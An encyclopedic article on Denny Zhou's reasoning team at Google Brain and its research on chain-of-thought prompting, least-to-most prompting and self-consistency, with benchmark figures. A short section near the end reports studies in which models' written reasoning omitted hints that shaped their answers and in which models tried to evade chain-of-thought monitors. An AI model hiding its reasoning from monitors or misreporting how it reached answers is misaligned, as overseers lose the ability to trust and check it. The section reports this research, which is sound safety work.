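# Denny Zhou's reasoning team at Google Brain and its research on how language models reason

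## How the team was founded and who worked in it

The computer scientist Denny Zhou founded the Reasoning team at Google Brain, an AI research group inside Google, and led it until he left for Meta, reportedly in early 2026. The team studied how to get language models to solve problems that take several steps, such as maths word problems. Its best-known methods, both from 2022, are chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps by showing it a few worked examples, and self-consistency, which has a model attempt a question many times and takes the most frequent answer.

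### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. If *x* is the question and *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁ are the tokens so far, then

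*y*ₜ = argmax *p*(*y* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

The alternative is sampling, which picks the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, so one question can lead to several different answers.

The prompt is the text that the model has to continue. It may be just the question, or it may start with a few exemplars (questions with their answers filled in), which the model then tends to imitate. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, but supervised fine-tuning does. Zhou (2025), in the slides *LLM Reasoning*, divides fine-tuning into two steps. The first is to collect problems with step-by-step solutions from human annotators. The second is to maximise the likelihood of those solutions, by adjusting the parameters θ to raise the sum of log *p*_θ(solution | problem) over the whole collection. The hope is that the model will then solve new problems without exemplars.

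GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems that OpenAI published in October 2021, became the team's main early benchmark. In a typical problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each. Calculating her daily income of 18 dollars takes subtraction and multiplication.

In *Large Language Model Reasoning*, a lecture he gave at Stanford in April 2025, Zhou defined reasoning narrowly, as the intermediate tokens between the input and the output. He said he had never joined the debate over whether language models can reason, since without a definition he had no idea what it was about. By his definition, a model that writes out wrong steps is still reasoning.

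### From graphs and crowds to programs

Zhou came to language models late. His listed publications begin in 2004 with work on learning from graphs, much of it with Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. In this work, a graph links similar items, and the labels of a few items spread along the links to the rest. He then spent about eleven years at Microsoft, where his main subject from 2012 was crowdsourcing. He studied how to infer the right label when many paid workers disagree, and how to pay them so that they skip questions they cannot answer. Self-consistency also gets one reliable answer from many unreliable ones, but Zhou derives that method from probability theory, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

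Zhou also co-wrote his first neuro-symbolic paper while at Microsoft. A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with a component that follows exact rules, typically an interpreter that runs programs the network writes. In *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (2016), Emilio Parisotto, Zhou and four others trained a network to write short programs that transform strings, from a few examples of inputs and outputs.

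Google had done similar work before Zhou arrived. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016), coauthored by Quoc Le, a senior researcher at Google, described a network, the "programmer", that turns a question into a program, and a Lisp interpreter, the "computer", that runs the program on the large knowledge base Freebase. Because the training data contained no correct programs, Liang and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a procedure that repeatedly looked for approximately correct programs and trained the network to imitate them.

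Zhou moved to Google in 2017 and continued in this direction. *Neural Logic Machines* (2019), which he wrote with Honghua Dong and others, described a network that learned rules on small problems, such as sorting a short list, and applied them to larger ones. Two 2020 papers, whose first author was Xinyun Chen, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, are closer to the team's later work. Both papers tried to supply the rationale behind a network's predictions. In her thesis, *Learning-Based Program Synthesis* (2022), Chen objected that the designers of deep networks had mostly built them to learn what to predict, without the rationale.

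The first paper, on the Neural Symbolic Reader, has Zhou, Le and Chen Liang among its authors. The system answers questions about a passage of text that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. One network reads the passage, a second writes a program, and the system runs that program over the passage. In the second paper, on neural-symbolic stack machines, a network operates a simple machine that stores and combines partial results. Chen tested it on SCAN, a benchmark in which a system translates commands built from words like "jump" and "twice" into sequences of actions. The method groups words that require the same operations, so the network can apply what it learned about "walk" to "jump". She reported full generalisation to unseen test cases.

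In both systems, the network writes steps, and carrying them out produces the answer. The network can only use steps for which somebody has defined an operation. When Chen and her co-authors removed the reader's counting and sorting operations, it failed on questions that the full version had answered correctly. Steps in ordinary language don't have this limit, but no interpreter runs them, so the model may carry out a step incorrectly after writing it.

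Zhou credits the idea of using ordinary language to Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), they collected algebra word problems with step-by-step solutions in natural language and trained a model to solve problems by generating such solutions. Zhou recalls that everyone else at the time used symbolic methods or search. He called the paper groundbreaking and urged his audience to read it. He cites it together with the stack-machine paper on the slide that defines reasoning.

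### Last letters and the summer of 2021

When Zhou founded the team, he made up a toy task of joining the last letters of the words in a phrase. For "artificial intelligence", the answer is "le". A model can answer immediately, or it can first write out its reasoning, that the last letter of "artificial" is "l" and the last letter of "intelligence" is "e", and then join them. Zhou said the task would not surprise anyone who knew program synthesis, and it is the same kind of task as the string problems in his 2016 paper, which he cites on the same slide.

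Zhou had first asked the models to join the first letters of words, and they did well. He thinks this was because the web is full of initials, so the models had already learned how to do it. When he switched to last letters, all the models failed. The two tasks differ only in which letter they take from each word, so a model that had learned the procedure should have managed both. This is a neat test, but Zhou gave no figures for either version and did not say which models he used.

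His second observation concerns supervised fine-tuning, the obvious remedy and the one Ling and colleagues had used. In the summer of 2021, as Zhou told it, the team found that it did not work well on reasoning. Collecting more training data and trying again did not solve the problem either. He concluded "don't scale blindly", because if the paradigm is wrong, more of the same will not fix it. The wording on the slides is a little milder, that scaling "does not help much".

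Zhou's account is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because he gave it from memory almost four years later and did not specify the model, the data or the size of the shortfall. The data is very unlikely to have been GSM8K, which OpenAI did not release until October 2021. The account is more useful as a record of what the team tried before it turned to prompting. The dates are consistent with this, since the chain-of-thought paper appeared in January 2022, about half a year after the disappointing summer.

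Google Research's profile *Denny Zhou* describes the team's aim as solving three long-standing challenges in machine learning by "teaching language models to reason". The challenges are learning from only a few examples or even from instructions alone, interpretability (whether people can follow how a system reaches its output), and generalisation to data unlike the training data. Last-letter concatenation, a spelling puzzle, is a small instance of the first and third. A person needs at most one example to learn it and can then do it with any words.

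It is unclear exactly when Zhou founded the team. He gave no date in the Stanford lecture, and there is none on his homepage or in Google's profile of him. The last-letter task dates from the founding and appears in the chain-of-thought paper, so the team must have existed by January 2022. If the "we" in Zhou's account of the previous summer means the team, it existed by mid-2021. The task also relies on language models having learned initials from the web, so a date much before 2020 is unlikely. The best guess seems to be 2020 or the first half of 2021.

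### Members and collaborators

It is harder to establish who belonged to the team than who wrote a paper, because papers from a large company laboratory often list people from several teams. One example is SpreadsheetCoder (2021), a system that suggests formulas in Google Sheets. According to Yale FDS's speaker biography *Denny Zhou*, which calls the team the "Reasoning Research Group", Zhou led the project. Chen, the paper's first author, thanks three mentors from a different group, Google Brain's program synthesis team, for their help with it. Zhou, Chen and the three mentors are all named on the paper.

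The team became known for three papers from the first half of 2022, on chain-of-thought prompting (January), self-consistency (March) and least-to-most prompting (May). Least-to-most prompting has a model break a problem into easier ones and solve those first. The table gives each person's place in the author lists of the conference versions, according to the entry *Denny Zhou* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The convention in machine learning is to list the person who did most of the work first and the senior author last, though not every paper follows it.

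| | Chain-of-thought prompting | Self-consistency | Least-to-most prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denny Zhou | 9th (last) | 8th (last) | 1st |
| Jason Wei | 1st | 2nd | 4th |
| Xuezhi Wang | 2nd | 1st | 6th |
| Dale Schuurmans | 3rd | 3rd | 7th |
| Ed Chi | 7th | 5th | 11th (last) |
| Quoc Le | 8th | 4th | 10th |
| Nathanael Schärli | – | – | 2nd |
| Le Hou | – | – | 3rd |

Jason Wei joined Google Brain as an AI Resident in October 2020 and became a research engineer in December 2021. The chain-of-thought paper, with Wei as first author, came out a month later. *Jason Wei CV* also lists a May 2022 Google blog post on the method, which he wrote with Zhou. Wei's earlier work at Brain was on instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. The main paper from that work has Le as last author and does not include Zhou. On his homepage, Wei says that his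 work "popularized" chain-of-thought prompting. He does not mention the Reasoning team there or in the CV. He was clearly central to the team's research, but it is less certain whether he formally belonged to it, and from when.

Xuezhi Wang, who received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2016, led the work on self-consistency, judging by the author list. An older speaker biography, Underline's *Xuezhi Wang*, places her at Google Brain and lists robustness and fairness first among her interests. Google Research's *Xuezhi Wang* now gives reasoning and systematic generalisation as her primary interests, and lists robustness and fairness as topics she has also worked on. She and Zhou alone wrote the 2024 paper on chain-of-thought decoding, a method that looks for reasoned answers without a special prompt. There is a strong case for counting her as a core member, although her profile does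 not mention the team either.

Xinyun Chen is the clearest personal link between the neuro-symbolic work and the language-model work. She met Zhou as a senior undergraduate, and he later hosted her internship at Google Brain. In her thesis, Chen writes that they collaborated throughout her doctorate and kept talking regularly after the internship ended. She did not co-write any of the three papers in the table. Her first paper with Zhou on prompting large language models came out in September 2022, after her thesis, and in 2023 she was first author of their paper on getting models to debug their own code. Her Google Research page still lists program synthesis and neural-symbolic reasoning among her interests.

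There is less evidence about Schuurmans, Schärli, Hou and Chi, and most of it is shared papers. Schuurmans had published with Zhou as early as 2006, long before either worked on chains of thought. Hou had worked with Zhou on training neural networks more efficiently. Several of Schärli's papers with Zhou study whether models can combine familiar pieces in new ways, as the work on stack machines also did. Chi is a co-author of all three papers in the table. Any of the four may have been in the team, but co-authorship alone doesn't show that they were.

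Le's name is on more of Zhou's papers from 2022 and 2023 than Schuurmans's or Schärli's, yet he is best regarded as a collaborator. At Google, he was working on networks that write programs before Zhou arrived, and he was the last author on instruction-tuning work in which Zhou had no part. More recently Tay, a Google DeepMind researcher who works on reasoning in Gemini, has written that he reports to Le. This is little direct evidence about 2021, but it is consistent with Le having been a senior colleague with people working under him.

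Wei left for OpenAI in February 2023. On 20 April, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory that built AlphaGo. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, reported that Demis Hassabis would run the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and that Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, would become chief scientist without large teams to manage. Zhou kept his position. That September, The Harvard Crimson introduced him as founder and lead of Google DeepMind's reasoning team in *Google DeepMind Researcher Discusses Emergence of Reasoning in AI* (2023). Zhou described his role the same way in the abstract of *LLM Reasoning*, a talk he gave at the University of Pennsylvania.

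## Prompting a model to write out its steps

Chain-of-thought prompting adds worked steps to the examples in a prompt and changes nothing else. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrated it with two word problems in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In the example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. In the new question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys six more. When the example gave only Roger's total, 11, the model answered the cafeteria question with 27. When the example also showed the working (Roger starts with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

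The model imitates the exemplar, and each step it writes stays in the text, so the 3 is already there when the model has to compute 3 + 6.

### The 2022 results

One author wrote eight exemplars by hand, and the team used the same eight for four of its five maths benchmarks. It tested five model families with greedy decoding and no further training: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2.

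The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of GSM8K problems with standard exemplars and 56.9% with chains of thought. The previous best, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned for the task and combined with a verifier. Chains of thought helped most on problems with several steps. On problems that take a single operation, they lowered GPT-3's score from 90.9% to 88.8%.

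The method also worked outside maths, though less dramatically. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. PaLM reached 75.6%, against 69.4% for the best earlier system, but this comparison mixes the effect of the steps with the effect of using a very large model. The appendix has a fairer one, 68.6% without steps and 77.8% with them. (The authors do not explain why the last figure differs from the 75.6% in the main text.)

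The exemplars for last-letter concatenation contained only two-word names. PaLM solved 7.6% of new two-word names without writing out steps and almost all of them with steps. With steps, it also solved 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names, on which standard prompting failed. A footnote supports Zhou's recollection that first letters were easy, as GPT-3 got nine out of ten common names right without any steps.

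Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and often did worse than they did with standard exemplars. The table gives some of the GSM8K scores.

| Model | Parameters | Standard exemplars | Chain-of-thought exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
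| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

PaLM's score already tripled at 62 billion parameters, so the threshold was rough from the start, and it has since fallen far. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raised the GSM8K score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 67.3% to 81.4% by starting its response with "Let's think step by step". In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that exemplars with steps help even a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the fall to better methods and to fine-tuning on chains of thought. If that is right, the threshold depended on how developers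 trained their models as well as on size.

### Why the steps help

Wei and colleagues altered the exemplars in three ways to find out where the gain came from. They reported results for all the variants on the LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters. Without these changes, it solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems with standard exemplars and 14.3% with chains of thought.

LaMDA scored 5.4% on GSM8K when the exemplars showed only an equation before the answer, so the benefit of full steps there is not just that the model writes down the equation before solving it. On MAWPS, an easier set, equations alone raised the score from 43.2% to 50.1%, and full steps raised it to 57.9%. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too hard to translate into an equation in one step. Their example is odd, because the model also got the arithmetic wrong. A player scores 4 points in 20 minutes and 25% more in the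 next 20, and the model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. The equation wrongly takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points, but it equals 9, which happens to be the right answer.

Another variant replaced the steps with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation. LaMDA scored 6.4%, which counts against the idea that a model only needs extra tokens, and so extra computation, before it answers. This evidence is limited, because the model hadn't been trained to use dots and the row of dots was usually shorter than a chain of thought.

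Finally, the team put the steps after the answer, and the model scored 6.1%. If the worked examples had only helped the model recall relevant knowledge, they should have helped there too. It seems the answer has to come after the steps and build on them.

Two years later, Zhou and three co-authors offered a mathematical explanation in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024). The models are all transformers, which pass a text through a fixed number of layers before producing each token. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so the number of layers (the depth) limits how many operations a transformer can do in sequence before each token. Zhou and his co-authors compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates.

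Let *n* be the length of the input, and fix both the depth of the transformer and the number of bits it uses for each number. Without intermediate tokens, such a transformer can only solve problems in the class AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, if AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. With *T*(*n*) intermediate tokens, where *T* is a polynomial, the result is

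SIZE[*T*(*n*)] ⊆ CoT[*T*(*n*), log *n*, 1].

The left side is the set of all problems that circuits with on the order of *T*(*n*) gates can solve. The right side is the set of problems that a constant-depth transformer can solve by writing on the order of *T*(*n*) tokens, using a constant number of bits per number and an internal vector for each token whose size grows only as log *n*. With polynomially many tokens, such a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

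Parity, or whether a string has an odd number of ones, is a simple example. It lies outside AC⁰, so no transformer of this kind can answer it directly for all lengths. A model can solve it easily by writing the running parity as intermediate tokens. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and each value depends only on the previous parity and one new digit.

The proof works the same way, with each token the transformer writes giving the value of one gate. The token's position encoding stores the type of the next gate and which two earlier values that gate needs. Attention, the part of a transformer that looks up other positions, fetches those values, and the rest of the layer computes the new one. The model writes the new value back into its input, so the computation for the next gate starts again from the bottom layer. Li and colleagues say dots don't help because a dot carries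 no result forward.

A transformer that writes out only about log *n* tokens is still limited to AC⁰, because there are polynomially many possible chains and a shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly concluded that a logarithmic number of steps adds little and a linear number adds more.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. In one, the model had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was usually around 20%, no better than guessing. To test whether the steps helped simply by providing more training data, they trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without writing them out as text to build on. Those models did much worse than models that wrote the steps, especially when they had few layers.

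However, the theorem only states that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. The parameters can differ for every input length, and the proof constructs them by putting an already known circuit into the position encodings. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied whether training can learn the parity of a subset of the input digits. They proved that gradient-based training on final answers alone needs many iterations, while a one-layer transformer also trained on the correct intermediate parities can learn the task in a single update. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the comparison to the parity of all the digits, again with a much better guarantee when there are intermediate steps.

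It is less clear how much of this applies to word problems. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while a GSM8K problem takes from two to about eight steps, and a network with dozens of layers might have room for those. The practical obstacle for such problems could be that the network has trouble learning to do the steps internally, rather than that it has too few layers.

### Problems harder than the exemplars

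Chain-of-thought prompting becomes unreliable as problems get longer than the exemplars. PaLM's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.8% to 63.0% when names grew from three words to four. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* with two rounds of prompting. In the first, the model splits the problem into parts. In the second, it solves them in order, and each prompt includes the answers so far.

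Given the list "think, machine, learning", the model first splits it into "think", "think, machine", and the full list. For "think, machine", it joins "k" and "e" to get "ke". For the full list, it starts from "ke", notes that "learning" ends in "g", and answers "keg". Each step only adds one letter to a previous answer, however long the list is.

With two exemplars and OpenAI's code-davinci-002, least-to-most prompting solved 94.0% of four-word lists and 74.0% of twelve-word lists. Chain-of-thought prompting fell from 84.2% to 31.8% over the same lengths, and eight exemplars raised its score on twelve-word lists only to 38.4%. Most of the least-to-most errors were dropped or duplicated letters.

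The result was more striking on SCAN, the command-translation benchmark from Chen's earlier work. In its hardest version, the test commands require longer action sequences than any in the training set. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 16.2% of these commands, and least-to-most prompting solved 99.7%. The least-to-most prompts used eight exemplars for splitting commands and 14 for translating them. Chen's stack machine had done as well, but it needed over 15,000 training examples. SCAN suits least-to-most prompting unusually well because its vocabulary is small enough for Zhou and colleagues to choose exemplars that cover the meaning of every command.

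Ordinary maths problems are harder to split. On GSM8K, the overall score rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%, although the score on problems with at least five steps rose from 39.1% to 45.2%. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve nearly all the problems it had failed if a person split them up first. With this method, much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the right subproblems. They also acknowledged that examples of how to split maths problems don't help with common-sense questions.

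### Doing without hand-written exemplars

Someone has to write exemplars for each kind of task, and small choices can matter. Wei and colleagues mention that two of them could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the exemplars. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, let the model write, and then prompted it again for the final answer. This raised a GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, compared with 48.7% for eight exemplars with steps. The gap was wider on PaLM, which scored 43.0% with the phrase and 56.9% with the exemplars. But the same phrase worked for arithmetic, last-letter and date problems, which suggests that the models already had much of the ability and the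 exemplars mainly brought it out.

In 2023, Zhou's team tried other ways to replace the exemplars. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, by Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, describes analogical prompting, in which the model recalls related problems and solves them before the one in the prompt. The model thus writes its own exemplars, which fit the question better than a fixed set would. Step-back prompting, from Zheng, Mishra and colleagues' *Take a Step Back*, has the model first answer a more general question, such as which law of physics applies.

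In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues automated the search for a good phrase. They showed a model earlier instructions with their scores on sample problems, had it propose better ones, scored those and repeated. The best known result is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", with which PaLM 2 scored 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.8% for Kojima's phrase. The instruction's content doesn't obviously explain the improvement, and a phrase found this way may be specific to one model.

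### Distraction, order and transfer

Some of the most useful criticism came from the team itself. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), with Zhou as last author, added irrelevant information to grade-school maths problems and found that accuracy dropped dramatically with every prompting method they tried. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did self-consistency. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built problems with controlled amounts of distraction and found that it still affected later models, both in their choice of steps and in their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more robust.

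The order of the sentences in a problem also matters. For *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), the team rearranged the facts in logic puzzles and in 220 GSM8K-style problems without changing the answers. Models did best when the facts appeared in the order a solution uses them, and other orders could lower performance by more than 30%. In the logic puzzles, models typically went wrong by inventing rules and facts. A person might also find a shuffled problem harder, but a model that had fully learned the procedure should not do this much worse.

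Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, objected more generally that models imitate the exemplars without learning the procedure behind them. They used Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about restacking blocks, and varied how general the exemplars were and how large the test problems were. Chains of thought helped substantially only when the exemplars were very specific to the type of problem, and the benefit shrank quickly once the stacks grew taller than those in the exemplars. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) likewise reports answers that match the style of the exemplars but are wrong. These findings fit the team's own last-letter results, and the least-to-most paper had already named problems harder than the exemplars as the method's main limitation. The Blocksworld results are good evidence that, at least in planning, what models pick up from exemplars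 can transfer to only a very narrow range of problems.

Writing out steps also helps with fewer kinds of tasks than the early results suggested. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large gains mainly in maths and logic.

### Models that already write steps

Many newer models write out steps without any special prompt, because their training included worked solutions, and exemplars add little for them. Cheng and colleagues found that exemplars with steps did not improve the maths reasoning of strong Qwen2.5 models over a plain instruction to reason step by step. They traced some of the apparent benefit of exemplars to a scoring error. The usual software took the last number in a response as the answer, but without exemplars the models often put the answer elsewhere. With this corrected, the plain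 instruction usually scored higher. Replacing half the words in the exemplars with "XXX" generally had little effect, so the models seem to have mostly ignored them.

Pushkin and colleagues found that exemplars can lower a model's score. Mathstral, a model specialised in maths, solved 83.8% of GSM8K with only the question in the prompt and at most 74.2% with exemplars from the dataset. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question alone raised the score to 86.1%, a gain of about two points, whereas GPT-3 gained 30 in 2022. Pushkin and colleagues report that Qwen scored at most 83.4% with exemplars and 88.6% without, but their table includes a variant with exemplars that scored 87.6%, so the harm to Qwen may be small. Exemplars written by the model itself did about as well as no exemplars, which suggests that much of the drop came from forcing an unfamiliar style on the model.

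*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), however, reports that a single exemplar raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME24, a set of competition problems, by 467% relative to direct prompting. A gain that large requires a baseline below 18%, so it may mostly reflect a poor baseline. Adding more exemplars rarely helped. Overall, hand-written exemplars now look like a method for weaker models, and the models in these experiments are far behind the best of 2026.

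### Whether the steps show how the model got its answer

Wei and colleagues called a chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". They wrote that it suggests how the model might have reached an answer, but that a full account of the computation remained an open question. They read 50 chains that led LaMDA to correct GSM8K answers and found nearly all of them logically sound. But a model could write a sound solution and still get its answer some other way.

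Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint made a model switch to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written steps mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

The theorem of Li and colleagues suggests that written steps should be more informative when a problem needs more serial computation than the model's layers can provide, because the model then has to put intermediate results into the text. It can follow a hint, however, without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found support for this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When they made tasks hard enough to require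 written reasoning, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing unless they received substantial help. Written steps therefore seem most trustworthy on difficult problems, though even there they may omit some of what influenced the answer.

Users may not see the full text of a model's reasoning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) notes that Gemini's public interface provides only a high-level summary of the model's thinking tokens.

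## Choosing among a model's answers

The most probable text a language model can write doesn't always contain its most probable answer. In his Stanford lecture, Zhou used this mismatch to explain self-consistency. Someone who asks a maths question wants the answer the model finds most probable, whichever way it gets there. Greedy decoding goes after the most probable response as a whole, steps and answer together. (It only approximates that, since it commits to one token at a time.)

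Write *r* for a reasoning path, meaning the steps of one chain of thought, and *a* for a final answer. Greedy decoding looks for the pair (*r*, *a*) with the highest probability. The user wants

*a*\* = argmaxₐ Σᵣ *P*(*r*, *a* | question),

where the sum covers every path that ends in *a*. As an invented example, suppose tickets cost 4 dollars, and a family buys three with a voucher for 2 dollars off the total. Suppose also that the model can write only five solutions.

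| Solution | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = 12 (forgets the voucher) | 0.30 | 12 |
| 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 − 2 = 10 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 4 + 4 + 4 − 2 = 10 | 0.20 | 10 |
| First ticket 4 − 2 = 2, then 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 3 × (4 − 2) = 6 (uses the voucher three times) | 0.10 | 6 |

The most likely single solution gives 12, which is wrong. The three solutions that give 10 have a combined probability of 0.60, so 10 is the model's most probable answer.

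Nobody can list every path for a real problem, but sampling makes this unnecessary. A random response ends in *a* with probability Σᵣ *P*(*r*, *a* | question), so the share of samples that end in *a* estimates the sum. In the ticket example, about 12 of 20 samples should give the answer 10. Self-consistency uses this estimate. It samples many responses, ignores the steps and takes the most frequent answer.

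Zhou's example was the GSM8K problem about duck eggs, with three sampled responses that gave 18, 26 and 18 dollars. The response that gave 26 set up the right expression, 2 × (16 − 4 − 3), but miscalculated it. The other two reached 18 by different steps, so a vote over final answers gives 18, although a vote over whole responses would have been a three-way tie. Zhou added that voting is unnecessary when a model answers without steps, because one can then get its probability for each answer directly.

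### How much voting helps

For *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 responses to each question and averaged the results over ten runs. They did no training and reused the exemplars from the chain-of-thought paper. The gains reported in their abstract all come from code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, but PaLM's gains were similar.

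| Benchmark | code-davinci-002, greedy | With voting | PaLM 540B, greedy | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.1% | 78.0% (+17.9) | 56.5% | 74.4% (+17.9) |
| SVAMP (maths) | 75.8% | 86.8% (+11.0) | 79.0% | 86.6% (+7.6) |
| AQuA (algebra) | 39.8% | 52.0% (+12.2) | 35.8% | 48.3% (+12.5) |
| StrategyQA | 73.4% | 79.8% (+6.4) | 75.3% | 81.6% (+6.3) |
| ARC-challenge (science) | 83.6% | 87.5% (+3.9) | 85.2% | 88.7% (+3.5) |

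These are large gains for such a simple change. Both GSM8K scores are far above the 55% of OpenAI's earlier fine-tuned system. Voting also made up for the accuracy lost on some tasks where writing out steps had lowered it. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% without steps, 81.0% with them and 88.4% with steps and voting.

Weak models gained less from voting. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, and LaMDA stayed at 8.2% on last-letter concatenation with four words. Voting can only select an answer that a model already gives fairly often.

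Variety in the reasoning steps seems to matter most. LaMDA scored 17.1% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 27.7% with voting over 40 samples. When Wang and colleagues instead put the prompt's examples in 40 different orders and voted over the greedy answers, it scored only 19.2%. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole response, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference for PaLM (74.1% with weighting, 74.4% without), because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

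Agreement among the samples is also a useful sign of accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that the two were strongly correlated on GSM8K, and Zhou said in the lecture that accuracy is nearly 100% when more than 80% of the samples agree. That threshold comes from one benchmark of fairly easy problems and may not hold for others.

Sampling 40 answers requires generating about 40 times as much text as sampling one. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which give most of the gain.

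More samples don't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives a particular wrong answer half the time and the right one 30% of the time, a vote over many samples is almost never right, which is worse than taking a single sample. Agreement among the samples is also misleading in such cases. Voting also ignores the quality of the reasoning steps. When asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US Albany, PaLM correctly answered "no" by comparing two slightly inaccurate population figures.

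### Answers that can't be counted

Voting requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, but two good summaries of a document will almost never be identical. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), Chen, Aksitov and colleagues put all the sampled responses into one prompt and asked the model to pick the most consistent one.

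In Zhou's example, the question is where people drink less coffee than in Mexico. One response lists Japan, China and the United Kingdom, a second lists Japan, China and India, and a third lists Japan, China, Saudi Arabia and India. No two lists match, but every country in the second also appears in at least one other response, so the second is the most consistent.

With eight samples, the method did about as well as ordinary voting where both were possible. PaLM 2 scored 90.2% on GSM8K with the method, 90.4% with voting and 85.7% with greedy decoding. On a benchmark of database queries, the method matched voting based on the queries' results, but without running the queries. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the share of PaLM 2's answers rated truthful rose from 62.1% to 67.7%.

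The results on summaries were mixed, and asking the model to pick the most detailed summary worked better than asking it to pick the most consistent one. Consistency may therefore not be the best criterion for open-ended writing. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell when the number of samples rose from eight to 16. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble with long prompts and doesn't count reliably, problems that a program that counts answers doesn't have.

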